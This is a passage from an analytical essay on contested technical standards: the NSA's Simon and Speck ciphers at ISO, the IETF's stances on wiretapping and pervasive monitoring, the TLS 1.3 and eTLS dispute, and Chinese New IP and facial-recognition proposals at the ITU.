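Designers of a new cipher normally publish a design rationale that explains why they made each choice, which attacks they tried and how secure they expect the cipher to be. Other cryptographers can then repeat the work and look for anything the designers missed. The NSA published no such analysis with Simon and Speck. About half of the experts who commented before the Jaipur meeting thought outsiders did not yet understand the ciphers' security well enough, and several asked for a rationale. An NSA designer told the meeting that providing a rationale was not the designers' job.

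The designer was also one of the project's two editors, both of whom worked for the NSA. In an ISO and IEC committee, editors propose how to answer each comment on a draft. When experts again questioned the ciphers' security in 2016, the editors replied that the committee had already decided to include them. The minutes they cited contained no clear decision on this.

The NSA relented in 2017, after losing a ballot, and circulated a 22-page paper. Much of the argument that followed was about the security margins of Simon and Speck. Both ciphers scramble data by repeating a simple step, called a round, and extra rounds make a cipher slower but harder to break. If a cipher has 40 rounds and the best known attack can defeat 30, the remaining ten give it a security margin of 25%. The NSA's paper put the two ciphers' margins at around 30% on average and over 25% in every case.

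Delegates tried to reproduce those figures from other statements in the paper and got lower ones. Only the smallest version of Simon had a margin above 30%, while the others ranged from 12.5% to 27.8%. No version of Speck exceeded 18.2%. The margins tended to shrink as the blocks got larger, and by then only the versions with the largest blocks were still under consideration.

The NSA replied that the delegates had misread a deliberately pessimistic estimate for Simon as an exact value. It then halved the estimate, from 50% to 25%. This may well have been an honest correction, but the paper did not show how the designers had arrived at either number. A design rationale should let readers follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The delegates' calculations showed that the evidence in this paper was not enough to do so, though they did not prove that the ciphers were weak.

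At a meeting in Berlin that October, the delegates asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics published later, and whether it knew of any others. The editors refused to answer. An intelligence agency may have an innocent reason to refuse, because an honest answer could reveal how good it is at breaking ciphers in general, but the committee could not tell whether that was the reason or whether the refusal was meant to hide a weakness. After the project had ended, the NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit Simon or Speck.

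### Three ballots and a cancellation

The committee circulated the draft to national bodies three times. At this stage, the leadership needed at least a two-thirds majority to declare a consensus.

| Ballot closed | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65.2% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68.2% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 63.6% |

The first ballot failed by one vote. Twenty-six countries abstained, more than voted either way, and many national bodies have no cryptographers who could assess such a proposal. At the next meeting, in Hamilton, New Zealand, the Americans agreed to drop every version with a block smaller than 128 bits, and the second ballot passed by one vote. Japan, Germany and Israel still opposed the ciphers. Since all three are close partners of the United States, and Russia had backed the proposal in 2015, the split did not follow the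 usual alliances.

Reuters presented the concessions as a retreat by the NSA, but ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* objects that the agency was about to get two ciphers into an ISO standard despite its record and its disregard for good practice in publishing them. The NSA could reasonably have complained that its opponents still wanted more after it had given up the smallest versions, which were the main attraction for tiny devices, and written the paper that delegates requested.

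Although the project had passed the threshold, the committee still found sustained opposition on substantial issues after the refusals in Berlin, so it ordered another ballot, which failed. When the working group met in Wuhan in April 2018, the editors took part over Skype and asked for a fourth ballot. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it, and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation.

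The working group added that its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security or quality. The NSA quotes this in its information paper and notes that a solid majority had supported the ciphers in every ballot. Both statements are accurate, but no more than a quarter of the votes can be negative in the next stage, the enquiry ballot, and even in August 2017 almost a third were negative.

### Why performance could not settle it

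Any laboratory can measure Speck's speed on a small processor, and the result does not depend on who designed the cipher. Security is harder to check, because tests can reveal a flaw but cannot prove that there is none. Outside checking normally compensates for doubts about a proposer, as it did in the invented example of endorsements. But delegates feared a flaw that the NSA could find and outsiders could not. The 70 papers were good evidence against ordinary mistakes but much weaker evidence against a flaw of that kind.

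The opponents therefore wanted the NSA to disclose its reasoning. Disclosure is no guarantee of honesty, because a designer could write a false rationale, but it gives outsiders specific statements to test, and a dishonest designer risks exposure. This may be a formality for a proposer whom delegates trust, but the NSA had to provide it before many delegates would consider the claim that its ciphers were simply good engineering. Dunkelman's remark suggests that some would probably have refused in any case.

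China had withheld more than the NSA had, because nobody could test WAPI's encryption without the cipher. Once China published the cipher, SMS4, cryptographers around the world could study it. SMS4 had contributed to WAPI's defeat, but in 2021, 15 years after its publication, ISO and IEC added it to their general standard for block ciphers under the name SM4.

After the vote in Wuhan, Tomer Ashur, who had represented Belgium, wrote on Twitter that he had been asked why delegates objected to Simon and Speck but were "seemingly fine" with Russian and Chinese algorithms (quoted in Tech Monitor). The question is fair, since Russia and China also have intelligence agencies. Delegates probably treated the proposals differently because they had documentary evidence of American interference in an ISO standard and nothing comparable for the other countries. That evidence is a reason to distrust the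 NSA, but only a weak reason to trust other proposers. A committee that asked every proposer for a design rationale would not have to rank them by reputation.

### Approval for radio tags

SC 31, which belongs to JTC 1 like SC 27 and writes standards for barcodes and radio tags, had its own projects for Simon and Speck. It published its standard for Simon, ISO/IEC (2018), on 18 October 2018, six months after the vote in Wuhan, and the one for Speck, ISO/IEC (2018), on 6 November.

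The two committees had somewhat different tasks. SC 27 had to decide whether the ciphers belonged in a general standard for engineers in any industry. SC 31 specified how a tag and a reader should use them, as parts of a series that also covers other ciphers, so a buyer who distrusts the NSA can choose another part. SC 31's members also come from a field where small circuits are very valuable. Even so, an engineer who sees "ISO/IEC" on the cover of an SC 31 standard is unlikely to know that SC 27, the committee with the cryptographers, had rejected the same ciphers.

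A new edition of the Speck standard, ISO/IEC (2026), replaced the first in March 2026. It still includes versions with 64-bit and 96-bit blocks, which the NSA had dropped in Hamilton to gain SC 27's support.

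## How internet engineers defined mass surveillance as a technical attack

The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 led many cryptographers at ISO to lose trust in the NSA. They also described intelligence agencies collecting internet traffic on an enormous scale. The engineers of the IETF classified this collection as an attack in the technical sense rather than condemning it as a violation of rights, so resisting it became part of their ordinary work. They had reached a similar result on police wiretaps in 2000, while declining to take any moral position.

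### Declining to design for wiretaps

Many countries require telephone companies by law to help the police listen to calls, and some telephone standards bodies had written interception functions into their standards. In 1999 an IETF working group was designing standards for phone calls over the internet, and some of its members asked whether to do the same. The leadership opened a mailing list called Raven to discuss it. The opening message, *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept*, also asked how a refusal would look to businesses and regulators, and whether leaving the work to others would weaken the IETF's control over its own standards.

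Close to 500 people subscribed, and 29 spoke at a plenary meeting in Washington. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap at all. Others argued that somebody would build wiretapping functions anyway, so the technology's developers should do it. Many spoke against and few spoke strongly in favour, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

The leadership then decided that the IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping. It gave its reasons in RFC 2804 (IETF, 2000), part of the "Request for Comments" series in which the IETF publishes its documents. Wiretapping laws differ between countries, so a worldwide body was the wrong place to design for them. An interception function also has to work without alerting the caller, so a system that includes one can never guarantee privacy. It makes the system more complex, which tends to create security flaws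 even when nobody is using the function. The police could also intercept unencrypted traffic with existing tools, and no engineering solution would help them once callers encrypted their conversations properly.

The leadership took no position on whether wiretapping was wrong. It explained that the IETF had no consensus on the matter, and that nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". But it observed that people tend to use effective tools for purposes their designers never intended.

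That prediction was sound. In 2004 and 2005, intruders whom the authorities never conclusively identified used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to wiretap about 100 people, including the prime minister. The disclaimer about morality is harder to accept in full, because the opponents of wiretapping got what they wanted and a technical justification let the abstainers go along with it.

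The IETF refused to include interception in its standards, but it welcomed the open publication of interception designs so that outsiders could find their faults. In October 2004 the network equipment maker Cisco published its own design as an RFC. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF when it adopted the wiretapping policy, was one of the RFC's three authors, as he noted in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (Baker, 2005). The IETF added a note referring readers to that policy for its reasons for leaving such designs to vendors. Cisco could therefore meet its customers' legal obligations while the IETF kept interception out of its own work.

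The 2000 policy defined wiretapping as the secret delivery of a message to a third party who is deliberately targeting one of the people communicating. Random monitoring of a large population did not count, unless someone then filtered the results to find particular people.

### "Attack" as a technical term

In November 2013, five months after the first Snowden disclosures, the IETF discussed mass surveillance at a plenary in Vancouver. After long exchanges on its mailing lists, it published its conclusion in May 2014 as RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014). The document defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers the content of messages or data about them, such as who is writing to whom. It differs from other surveillance in being indiscriminate and very large in scale. The definition of wiretapping used in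 2000 had excluded random monitoring because it had no target, but by 2014 the lack of a target was considered part of the problem.

The argument depends on defining an "attack" as any behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement. Unlike an attack in the everyday sense, it need not be hostile. Someone who records a conversation that the parties meant to keep private is attacking it, whether they work for an intelligence agency, an advertising company or a criminal gang. All three can use the same techniques, so a protocol cannot stop the criminals and let the others through. Farrell and Tschofenig conclude that motive is irrelevant to how engineers should respond, and that engineers should try to make mass surveillance harder, as they already do with other attacks.

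Each step after the definition is good engineering. A protocol has no way to detect, for example, whether a warrant authorises the surveillance. The value judgement is in the definition, which uses the wishes of the communicating parties to decide what counts as an attack. A government that believes it may lawfully read foreigners' email would also give weight to its own purposes.

"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" also has difficulty excluding purpose altogether. It accepts that some monitoring can be beneficial and not part of any attack, such as inspecting packets to manage a network or messages to filter spam. The definition can accommodate spam filtering because people who sign up for a filter have agreed to it. But few customers knowingly agree to their operator inspecting packets, so the exception for network management seems to rest at least partly on why the operator is looking.

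Anyone writing an IETF specification had to be able to say, if asked, whether pervasive monitoring was relevant to the work and how they had considered it. They did not have to add a section on the subject, and the IETF ruled out making networks unmanageable for the sake of privacy. Still, the requirement shifted the burden of explanation to engineers whose designs exposed users' data, and reviewers could object to the exposure without mentioning the NSA.

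The IETF presented this as its "technical assessment" and placed the legal and political side of surveillance outside its scope. Outsiders saw a political purpose in it. The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) put that purpose in its headline. The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2014), in *RFC 7258 : Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, praised the document as excellent and called it "100 % politique" (100% political).

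### How TLS 1.3 protects old messages

Browsers secure their connections to websites with Transport Layer Security (TLS), an IETF protocol. Before the browser and the website can encrypt their traffic, they need a shared secret that no eavesdropper can work out. Older versions of TLS allowed a method called static RSA, in which the browser generated the secret and encrypted it with the site's public key, so that only the site's private key could decrypt it. Sites often kept the same private key for years. A spy could therefore record encrypted traffic, obtain the key later by theft or court order, and then read the traffic.

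The alternative is called ephemeral Diffie-Hellman. A version with tiny numbers shows how it works. Everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The browser secretly picks 6, calculates 5⁶ and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 8. The site secretly picks 15 and does the same with 5¹⁵, which gives 19. Each side then raises the number it has received to the power of its own secret:

19⁶ leaves a remainder of 2, and 8¹⁵ also leaves a remainder of 2.

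Both now share the secret 2, although neither has sent it. A listener has seen only 5, 23, 8 and 19. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can work out the secret from these. Both sides then delete the 6 and the 15 and choose new numbers for the next connection. Because the deleted numbers can't be stolen later, past conversations stay private even if the site's long-term key leaks. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

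In March 2014 the chairs of the TLS working group asked its mailing list to confirm a decision to remove static RSA from the next version, TLS 1.3. Salowey announced the list's agreement the following month in *Confirming Consensus on removing RSA key Transport from TLS 1.3* (2014). The chairs' reasons were that static RSA lacked forward secrecy, that only the browser contributed to the secret, and that RSA was gradually weakening. They added that fewer options would make the protocol's security easier to analyse.

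Nothing on that list mentions surveillance, and the decision came a few weeks before RFC 7258, so the new policy cannot be said to have caused it. But the Vancouver plenary had already taken place, and the engineers probably had mass surveillance in mind. Static RSA was already a weakness by ordinary standards, and the disclosures made it much easier to imagine who would exploit it.

### The banks arrive late

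Many large companies had come to depend on that weakness. A bank could give copies of its private keys to inspection machines on its own network, which then decrypted a copy of the traffic without slowing it down. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the working group on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of an American financial industry association, and asked the group to delay TLS 1.3 until it had a workable replacement for this method. BITS represented about 100 of the country's 150 largest financial companies.

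The letter explained that banks inspected traffic to detect malware, fraud and data leaks, and to trace faults through many layers of equipment. The law also required them to keep the communications of certain employees, such as brokers, in readable form. Kennedy saw problems with each alternative. Software on each employee's computer was unsuitable for supervision because the employee controlled the computer. Saving the temporary keys for every connection would be impractical on busy servers. Machines that intercepted and re-encrypted each connection would add delay and new points of failure.

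These were real difficulties, and the banks had also invested heavily in the existing machines. Kenny (2016), a participant who signed only with that name, replied "no", because "We're trying to build a more secure internet". Kenny added that the group was on its fifteenth draft and had dropped static RSA about a dozen drafts earlier. Ekr (2016), in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, was more helpful and asked BITS to describe its requirements in a "protocol-neutral fashion", meaning that the banks should say what they needed to achieve without assuming that RSA was the way to do it.

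Other participants pointed out that the banks could get most of what they wanted without any change to the standard. Hugo (2016) noted that a server can reuse its secret number. In the example above, if the site always picks 15, an inspection machine given that number can calculate the shared secret from the browser's 8. Hugo then wondered whether it was wise to put such "surveillance-friendly ideas" in people's minds.

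The banks and their suppliers nevertheless wanted a published standard that products could follow. CyberScoop reported that industry groups including Microsoft, Facebook and Google had turned down the proposal. A technology industry representative said the banks would have to build the decryption equipment themselves. In *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, a December 2018 mailing-list discussion, one participant said the IETF had considered the idea for more than a year and found no consensus even to start work on it.

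RFC 7258 gave the opponents limited support here. A bank often owns the machines at both ends of a connection on its internal network. In that case, its inspection does not subvert the intent of the communicating parties, so it is not an attack by the IETF's definition. The opponents had a better argument, which was that a method for the bank's inspectors would work equally well for anyone who stole the key or forced a website to hand it over.

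### ETSI publishes the variant

The supporters of inspection took their work to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. In October 2018, two months after the IETF published TLS 1.3, ETSI issued a specification for "Enterprise TLS", or eTLS. According to the text quoted by Belyavsky (2018), who began the mailing-list discussion, eTLS differs from TLS 1.3 in two ways. The server uses a fixed key, and its certificate (the file that proves its identity) contains a notice that eTLS is in use. ETSI (2018) announced that industry had created the standard "for industry" and listed much the same needs as the banks had, including compliance, troubleshooting and detecting attacks.

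ETSI and the IETF agreed on how the mathematics worked. ETSI described its specification as an "implementation variant" of TLS 1.3. The IETF's security directors replied that a fixed key broke the assumptions behind TLS 1.3 and produced a "qualitatively different protocol" (IETF, 2018). They objected mainly to the name. They said ETSI had promised in 2017 not to call the result TLS, and that engineers and users would now be confused about how secure it was. In March 2019 ETSI renamed the specification Enterprise Transport Security. *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* (Gillmor, 2018) proposed that browsers and other software refuse to connect to servers that used the variant, but the draft expired without becoming a standard.

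The dispute continues as engineers prepare for quantum computers, which could break Diffie-Hellman. In June 2026 ETSI published a successor, *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)*. In the new quantum-resistant methods, the server normally generates fresh random data for each connection, but QSETS calculates the data from a long-lived secret that inspection machines also hold. According to ETSI, this affects "only" the forward secrecy of each session, but the IETF had removed static RSA to guarantee that property. QSETS also has an optional version without the notice in the certificate, for cases where the other side has learned about the inspection in some other way. A browser then has no standard signal that someone else can read the connection.

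### What happened to arguments about rights

In October 2014, five months after RFC 7258, two human rights advocates proposed that the IETF community study how protocols affect human rights. They then founded a group in the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research arm. The anthropologist Corinne Cath-Speth studied the group for *Changing Minds and Machines* (2021), drawing on three years of fieldwork, 65 interviews and the archives. Cath-Speth also took part in the group and co-wrote its guidelines, RFC 8280, with Niels ten Oever. An earlier article by Cath-Speth and Luciano Floridi had argued that the IETF had a moral obligation to promote human rights. Taking part gave Cath-Speth unusual access to the group, but also a stake in its success.

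The group began with freedom of expression and freedom of association, partly because one founder's employer had a US government grant for work on protocols and rights. Engineers objected that choosing a few rights was itself a political judgement, so the advocates widened the work to all the rights in the United Nations' declaration and its two main treaties. This strengthened the case for the engineers' next objection, that those treaties bind governments and the IETF was not one. The advocates' answer to that strengthened the case for a third objection. From 2018 many worried that talk of human rights would attract governments and turn the IETF into something like the ITU.

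Some engineers also maintained that human rights were not involved because their protocols connected machines. In private, many told Cath-Speth otherwise. One called the denial a fig leaf and said that "we do do politics, we just don't tell anybody". They feared that admitting this would drive away participants, encourage a rival organisation or invite governments to take over. Cath-Speth calls this "engineered innocence", meaning that the engineers know their work is political but present it as purely technical to protect the institution. The interviews are some of the most direct evidence that neutrality claims can be deliberate, though Cath-Speth selected the interviewees through existing contacts and their recommendations.

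The advocates published their guidelines in late 2017. Nine engineers tested them on protocols under development. They found the guidelines interesting but thought most of the problems arose when companies deployed a protocol, after the IETF had finished with it. Few others used the guidelines. The first IETF document with a section on human rights, published in 2019, described a method for secure passwords. Its author compared the method to a weapon and cited the right to bear arms, a US constitutional right that is not in the UN declaration.

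Northeastern University's *Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force* covers 3,377 emails from 1992 to early 2025 that contain the words "human rights". A language model scored each email as 1 if it supported considering human rights in standards, −1 if it opposed this, and 0 if it was neutral or irrelevant. Emails averaged 0.51 on the human rights group's list and 0.14 on the IETF's general discussion list. On the general list, people who joined the debate since 2013 were slightly less supportive than those who joined earlier. The gap between the two lists is large, but the averages are a poor measure of how strongly anyone felt because irrelevant emails pull them towards zero.

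Researchers disagree about why the advocates had so little success. Milton Mueller and Farzaneh Badiei blame the advocates for exaggerating how far protocols determine what happens in society. Cath, in *The Technology We Choose to Create*, attributes it more to the engineers' belief that they should not prescribe how people use their technology. Ten Oever's dissertation, *Wired norms* (2020), examines four conflicts over norms at the IETF and two other internet bodies. It concludes that these bodies exist to connect more networks, and that they resist any norm that might interfere with this.

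Ten Oever's explanation fits RFC 7258 fairly well, because two networks can encrypt their traffic and remain connected. Privacy also had advantages that had little to do with the wording. Many engineers already cared about it, and they could express it as a protocol property, such as forward secrecy. It is much harder to say what a protocol must do to respect freedom of association. Since privacy had all these advantages at once, nobody can tell from this case how much the technical language contributed.

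### Did the engineers make law?

A bank's compliance officer could reasonably complain that engineers, many of them employed by large technology companies, had decided a question of public policy and called their decision a technical assessment. Cath-Speth's interviews make this complaint more serious because they suggest that some of the engineers knew they were making a policy decision.

The threat of mass surveillance was real, and anyone could test the IETF's remedy. An engineer can record a connection and try to decrypt it with the server's long-term private key. This works with static RSA and fails with ephemeral keys, no matter who tries it, so accepting the IETF's claim did not require trusting the people who made it. ISO delegates had no such test for Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the NSA, and had to wonder what the agency knew and would not tell them.

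The word "law" also overstates the IETF's power. Its standards are voluntary. The banks could object on a public mailing list, but they first used it more than two years after the decision. Yet a voluntary standard can be hard to avoid. Kennedy expected browser makers would eventually drop the previous version of TLS and force the banks to move, and a later draft submitted to the IETF proposed ending RSA key exchange in TLS altogether.

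The test shows that a key that lets a supervisor read a broker's messages also lets a thief read them, but it cannot determine whether protection from the thief is worth the supervisor's loss of access. American regulators already required firms to keep those messages, and the IETF left the banks to find another way to comply.

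## China's proposals on internet design and facial recognition at the ITU

In September 2019, Huawei and its partners proposed that the ITU, a body of governments, begin work on a successor to the Internet Protocol (IP). They never asked the IETF, which maintains IP, to do this work. By contrast, supporters of the banks' plan for inspecting encrypted traffic went to ETSI only after the IETF turned them down. Chinese companies had also been drafting an ITU standard for facial recognition in surveillance systems since 2017. Proponents of both projects presented them as ordinary engineering, while critics described them as instruments of state control.

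### What Huawei and its partners asked for

In *New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019), China Mobile, China Unicom, Huawei and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited the ITU's standardisation arm to discuss a "strategy transformation". According to Sharp's (2020) discussion paper for the Internet Society, *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*, they wanted long-term research leading to a "top-down design for the future network". Their reasons were that the existing network was built only for telephones and computers, that newer kinds of network risked becoming separate "islands", and that security needed to improve.

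Huawei explained the design in a tutorial at the same meeting. Five months later, a Huawei consultant presented most of it again at an ITU workshop for African countries in Abuja. The slides in *New IP based Networks* (Carugi, 2020) describe three main changes.

The first change is to addresses. An IP address has a fixed length of 32 or 128 bits and identifies a point on the network. A New IP address could be any length, so a tiny sensor could use a short one. The address could identify a person, a service or a film as well as a machine.

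New IP would also guarantee delivery times. The existing IP passes packets along as fast as conditions allow, so they are occasionally slow to arrive. Huawei wanted routers to reserve capacity so that no packet exceeded a set delay, such as 20 milliseconds for virtual reality or 5 for self-driving cars.

Finally, each packet would carry new fields containing instructions for routers, such as not to drop the packet, and permission to follow those instructions.

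Guaranteed delivery brings back much of what telephone carriers wanted from virtual circuits in the 1970s, including a service they could charge extra for. Huawei also had a product interest. Sharp found that the tutorial's transport section described features of Huawei's Big Packet Protocol, when it should have set out requirements that any design could meet.

The applications included remote surgery, automated factories and, most demanding of all, holograms. For a 70-inch hologram, Carugi multiplied the number of pixels by 24 bits per pixel and 60 frames per second, and divided by 1,000 for compression:

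1,536,000 × 864,000 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 1.9 trillion bits per second.

Streaming a high-definition film takes a few million. The arithmetic is correct, but the compression ratio is a guess about a technology that hardly exists. A ratio ten times better would cut the result to a tenth.

### Which limits were real

The claim about telephones and computers was wrong. In its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), the IETF pointed out that billions of other devices were already online and that it had published advice in 1999 on using satellite links. Sharp cited a 1977 demonstration that connected a radio network, a satellite network and the ARPANET.

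The worry about islands was equally weak. The internet already consists of some 60,000 independent networks, and Sharp blames most failures to connect them on business and policy disputes that no protocol can resolve. New IP would probably have made matters worse. Durand (2021), a technologist at ICANN (the organisation that coordinates domain names), makes clear in the presentation *New IP* that the protocol is not compatible with IP. The sponsors complained that separate networks would need complex "translators", but the IETF noted that their own mixture of address types would need translators too.

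Huawei was right that ordinary IP does not guarantee a limit on delay. The IETF implicitly acknowledged this when it listed its own working group on "deterministic networking" among the efforts to provide such a guarantee. Its other examples, such as video calls and games, show only that IP is usually fast enough for uses that can tolerate occasional disruption. Sharp concedes that the existing projects mostly concern networks under a single operator. No widely used method could guarantee a limit on delay across several companies' networks.

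The IETF had tried to solve this problem in the 1990s, when it published a system for reserving capacity on routers. Manufacturers built it, but it never became a general service on the internet. Operators would have had to agree on prices, bill one another and set aside capacity that other customers could have used. Huawei's tutorial did not address these obstacles, so it identified a real gap without explaining why a new protocol would close it.

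Some of the targets were also physically impossible to meet over long distances. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The future uses discussed at the ITU required a response within one millisecond, so the computer providing it could be at most 100 kilometres away. Carugi's slides cite a test of robotic surgery at a distance of 1,200 miles, where the signal alone would take about 19 milliseconds to go there and back, regardless of what the packets contained.

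The security problems were real, but most already had remedies. For instance, attackers can put a false sender's address on a packet. Engineers had standardised ways to stop this years earlier, but many operators had never switched them on. Operators would have been just as reluctant to adopt a new standard unless governments made it compulsory.

### Engineering objections and political ones

The IETF saw no evidence that a "monolithic 'New IP'" was needed and warned that a wholesale replacement would damage the connections between networks. RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, called the technical case flawed and the alternatives "unrealistic and unproven" in its *Response to "New IP, Shaping Future Network" proposal* (2020). Both organisations also complained of duplication, and neither mentioned surveillance or the Chinese government.

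The IETF and RIPE NCC had interests of their own. The IETF reminded the ITU that it holds the copyright in the Internet Protocol specifications and controls changes to them, and asked the ITU not to accept proposals to alter them until the IETF had discussed those proposals. In *ITU-T SG13 / FG NET-2030*, a mailing-list discussion of November 2019, the former IETF chair Russ Housley had warned of an effort "to take over" work that the IETF led. RIPE NCC had even more at stake, because Huawei proposed in its slides to manage network resources with a blockchain, a shared ledger, in place of the existing "tree-like system" that RIPE NCC is part of.

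The engineering arguments against New IP still hold up, and ETNO, the association of Europe's telecommunications carriers, supported them. It rejected New IP because nobody had established a need for it and the ITU would be duplicating the IETF's work. ETNO's opposition is better evidence for these arguments than the IETF's, because carriers would have sold the guaranteed delivery and their predecessors had wanted virtual circuits badly enough to push X.25 through the ITU in 1976.

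Press coverage of New IP focused on control. Engadget's *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch* (2020) cites a March 2020 Financial Times report that New IP would include a "shut up command" allowing a central part of the network to cut off an address. Input's *China wants to develop authoritarian friendly internet protocol* reports that the United States and Britain were concerned about a top-down protocol, while Russia and possibly Saudi Arabia supported it. *Technical standards and human rights* (Caeiro, Jones and Taylor, 2022) argues that the design would give surveillance data to internet providers and the governments they work with.

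Milton Mueller, who had criticised human rights advocates for exaggerating the power of protocols, thought this was hysteria. In *About that Chinese reinvention of the Internet* (2020), written for the Internet Governance Project, he argued that no existing specification showed whether New IP would make communication more or less authoritarian. He added that governments already censored and spied with the existing protocols, and that they would never agree on who should hold a central off switch. He attributed the alarm partly to Oxford Information Labs, Taylor's consultancy, which was preparing a paper on the subject for NATO. Mueller also played the proposal down as a white paper calling for a research group, although its sponsors had asked to transform the ITU's standards work.

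The slides partly support the critics. They include a "Shutoff Protocol", and the diagram puts an "ID authenticator" and an "auditing agent" in each network. They also describe identifiers that are both "anonymous" and "auditable", which suggests that strangers could not identify a sender but the sender's network could. Internet providers can usually identify senders on their own networks today, though routers elsewhere do not check who sent each packet.

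The slides do not assign control of the off switch to a central authority or a government. They describe the security design as a defence against floods of unwanted traffic. The same idea appears in the Accountable Internet Protocol, an academic design from 2008 in which the victim of a flood sends a shut-off message to the attacking machine. Huawei had not supplied enough detail to show whether victims would have kept control of the off switch in its version.

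Durand offers a better argument for the danger to privacy, because it assumes nothing about anyone's motives. Reserved capacity is expensive, so operators would need to charge individual users across the world. Secure billing would require every router to verify who sent every packet. On this view, "population control becomes a key feature" of the network even if its designers only wanted to improve holographic communication. Durand's argument is inferred from the design, not from anything the sponsors wrote, and operators might have found a cruder way to bill users.

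The proposal's text therefore directly supports the objections about engineering and duplication, while the case about state control depends on assumptions about what the text leaves out. Those omissions were themselves a reason to refuse, because a delegation that asks governments to replace a working protocol should be able to tell them who could disconnect whom.

### The outcome of New IP

By a July 2020 meeting, supporters of New IP were calling it "Future Vertical Communication Networks". Badran (2022) notes in *Internet Evolution Approaches* that they had not changed the text of the research questions they wanted the ITU to adopt. In December 2020, the two ITU study groups responsible declined to take up the questions and agreed to stop discussing New IP at least until the ITU's standardisation assembly in March 2022.

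A related ITU group, chaired by Richard Li of Huawei, had been working since 2018 on what networks would need by 2030. When it sent its final reports to the IETF, the IETF replied that they lacked the "clarity and specificity" needed to start writing standards.

Engineers at Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, later applied New IP to communication inside and between vehicles, as Han describes in *Study for In-Vehicle-Network and New V2X Architecture by New IP*. Durand expected the question to return with 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and feared that China and the West might build incompatible versions.

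The two bodies have since discussed narrower matters. In April 2025 the IETF sent a *Response to "LS on new work item QSTR.MVC"* (2025), about an ITU project on checking whether equipment conforms to SRv6. SRv6 is an IETF technology in which a packet carries a list of instructions for the routers it passes. It resembles one of Huawei's requests, but it works within the current version of IP and the IETF controls the specification.

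Durand traces New IP to a group that the European standards body ETSI set up in 2015 to explore new protocols. The group also gave rise to a project to remove the IP header altogether. When the group sent its scenarios to the IETF's Internet Architecture Board, the board thanked it for the chance to comment (IAB's *Liaison Statement to ETSI NGP ISP* (2017)). John Day, who worked on OSI, has proposed another replacement for IP, with the support of Louis Pouzin, the French pioneer of datagrams. Neither the ETSI group's work nor Day's proposal caused nearly as much alarm as New IP, surely in part because no ministry sponsored them and their backers did not ask a body of governments to take charge.

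### A facial recognition standard that never appeared

The Financial Times had reported on the other Chinese project in December 2019, using leaked documents. ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. A draft required systems to store people's race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reports that it also suggested using the technology for policing, monitoring employees and finding particular people in a crowd.

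The ITU's public records confirm that China Telecom submitted its *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017), with an initial text, in September 2017. That November, the ITU registered a project whose title specified surveillance, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The public records do not confirm the contents, since only ITU account holders can open the draft of October 2019.

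If the press accounts are accurate, the intended uses were a matter of policy, and the list of features involved policy as well as engineering. Software can match a photograph to a stored face without a field for race. Such a field lets an operator search for everyone of a given race, and it is hard to see why equipment from different makers would need it to work together.

Journalists expected the draft on facial recognition to go through the ITU's faster approval process. In March 2020, three months after their reports, the ITU moved it to the slower process for texts with policy implications. In April 2021 the study group agreed to stop work. The ITU therefore never adopted a text from this project, although people still refer to the leaked draft as if it had.

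The ITU recorded no reason for either decision. Publicity may well have prompted the first, since the draft was about equally intrusive before and after the newspaper saw it. Chinese policy was also changing, though only the timing connects that change with the end of the project. In the same month, China's own committee for security standards published draft requirements for how organisations collect, process and share facial recognition data, as Hunton Privacy Blog's *China publishes draft security standard on facial recognition* (2021) reports.

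The ITU continued to pass related standards. It had already adopted *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019), which covers searching large collections of surveillance video, detecting events and predicting what will happen next. In December 2022 it published *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems*, which grades cameras by what they can analyse. A project on *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* has carried over into the 2025–2028 study period and is on the faster approval process. Number-plate recognition can also reveal where a person goes, but the ITU has so far treated it as a technical subject.

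The group responsible for these standards was open about its commercial purpose. Its mandate, *Intelligent visual systems and services*, cites a forecast that the market for visual surveillance would grow from $36.9 billion in 2018 to $68.3 billion in 2023, and calls for standards to "support the development of the industry". The mandate lists sixteen study topics, one of which covers both privacy and security.

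### Why a voluntary ITU standard matters

Rich countries can choose among many standards bodies and afford to write their own rules. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they "don't have the resources to develop standards themselves". States in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy, and some also buy the equipment. Uganda, for example, bought facial recognition cameras from Huawei.

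In June 2019 the ITU accepted a standard for smart street lights from ZTE and China Mobile that closely mirrored ZTE's product, including the option of a video camera on the lamppost. A supplier whose product matches the standard has an advantage in the next tender.

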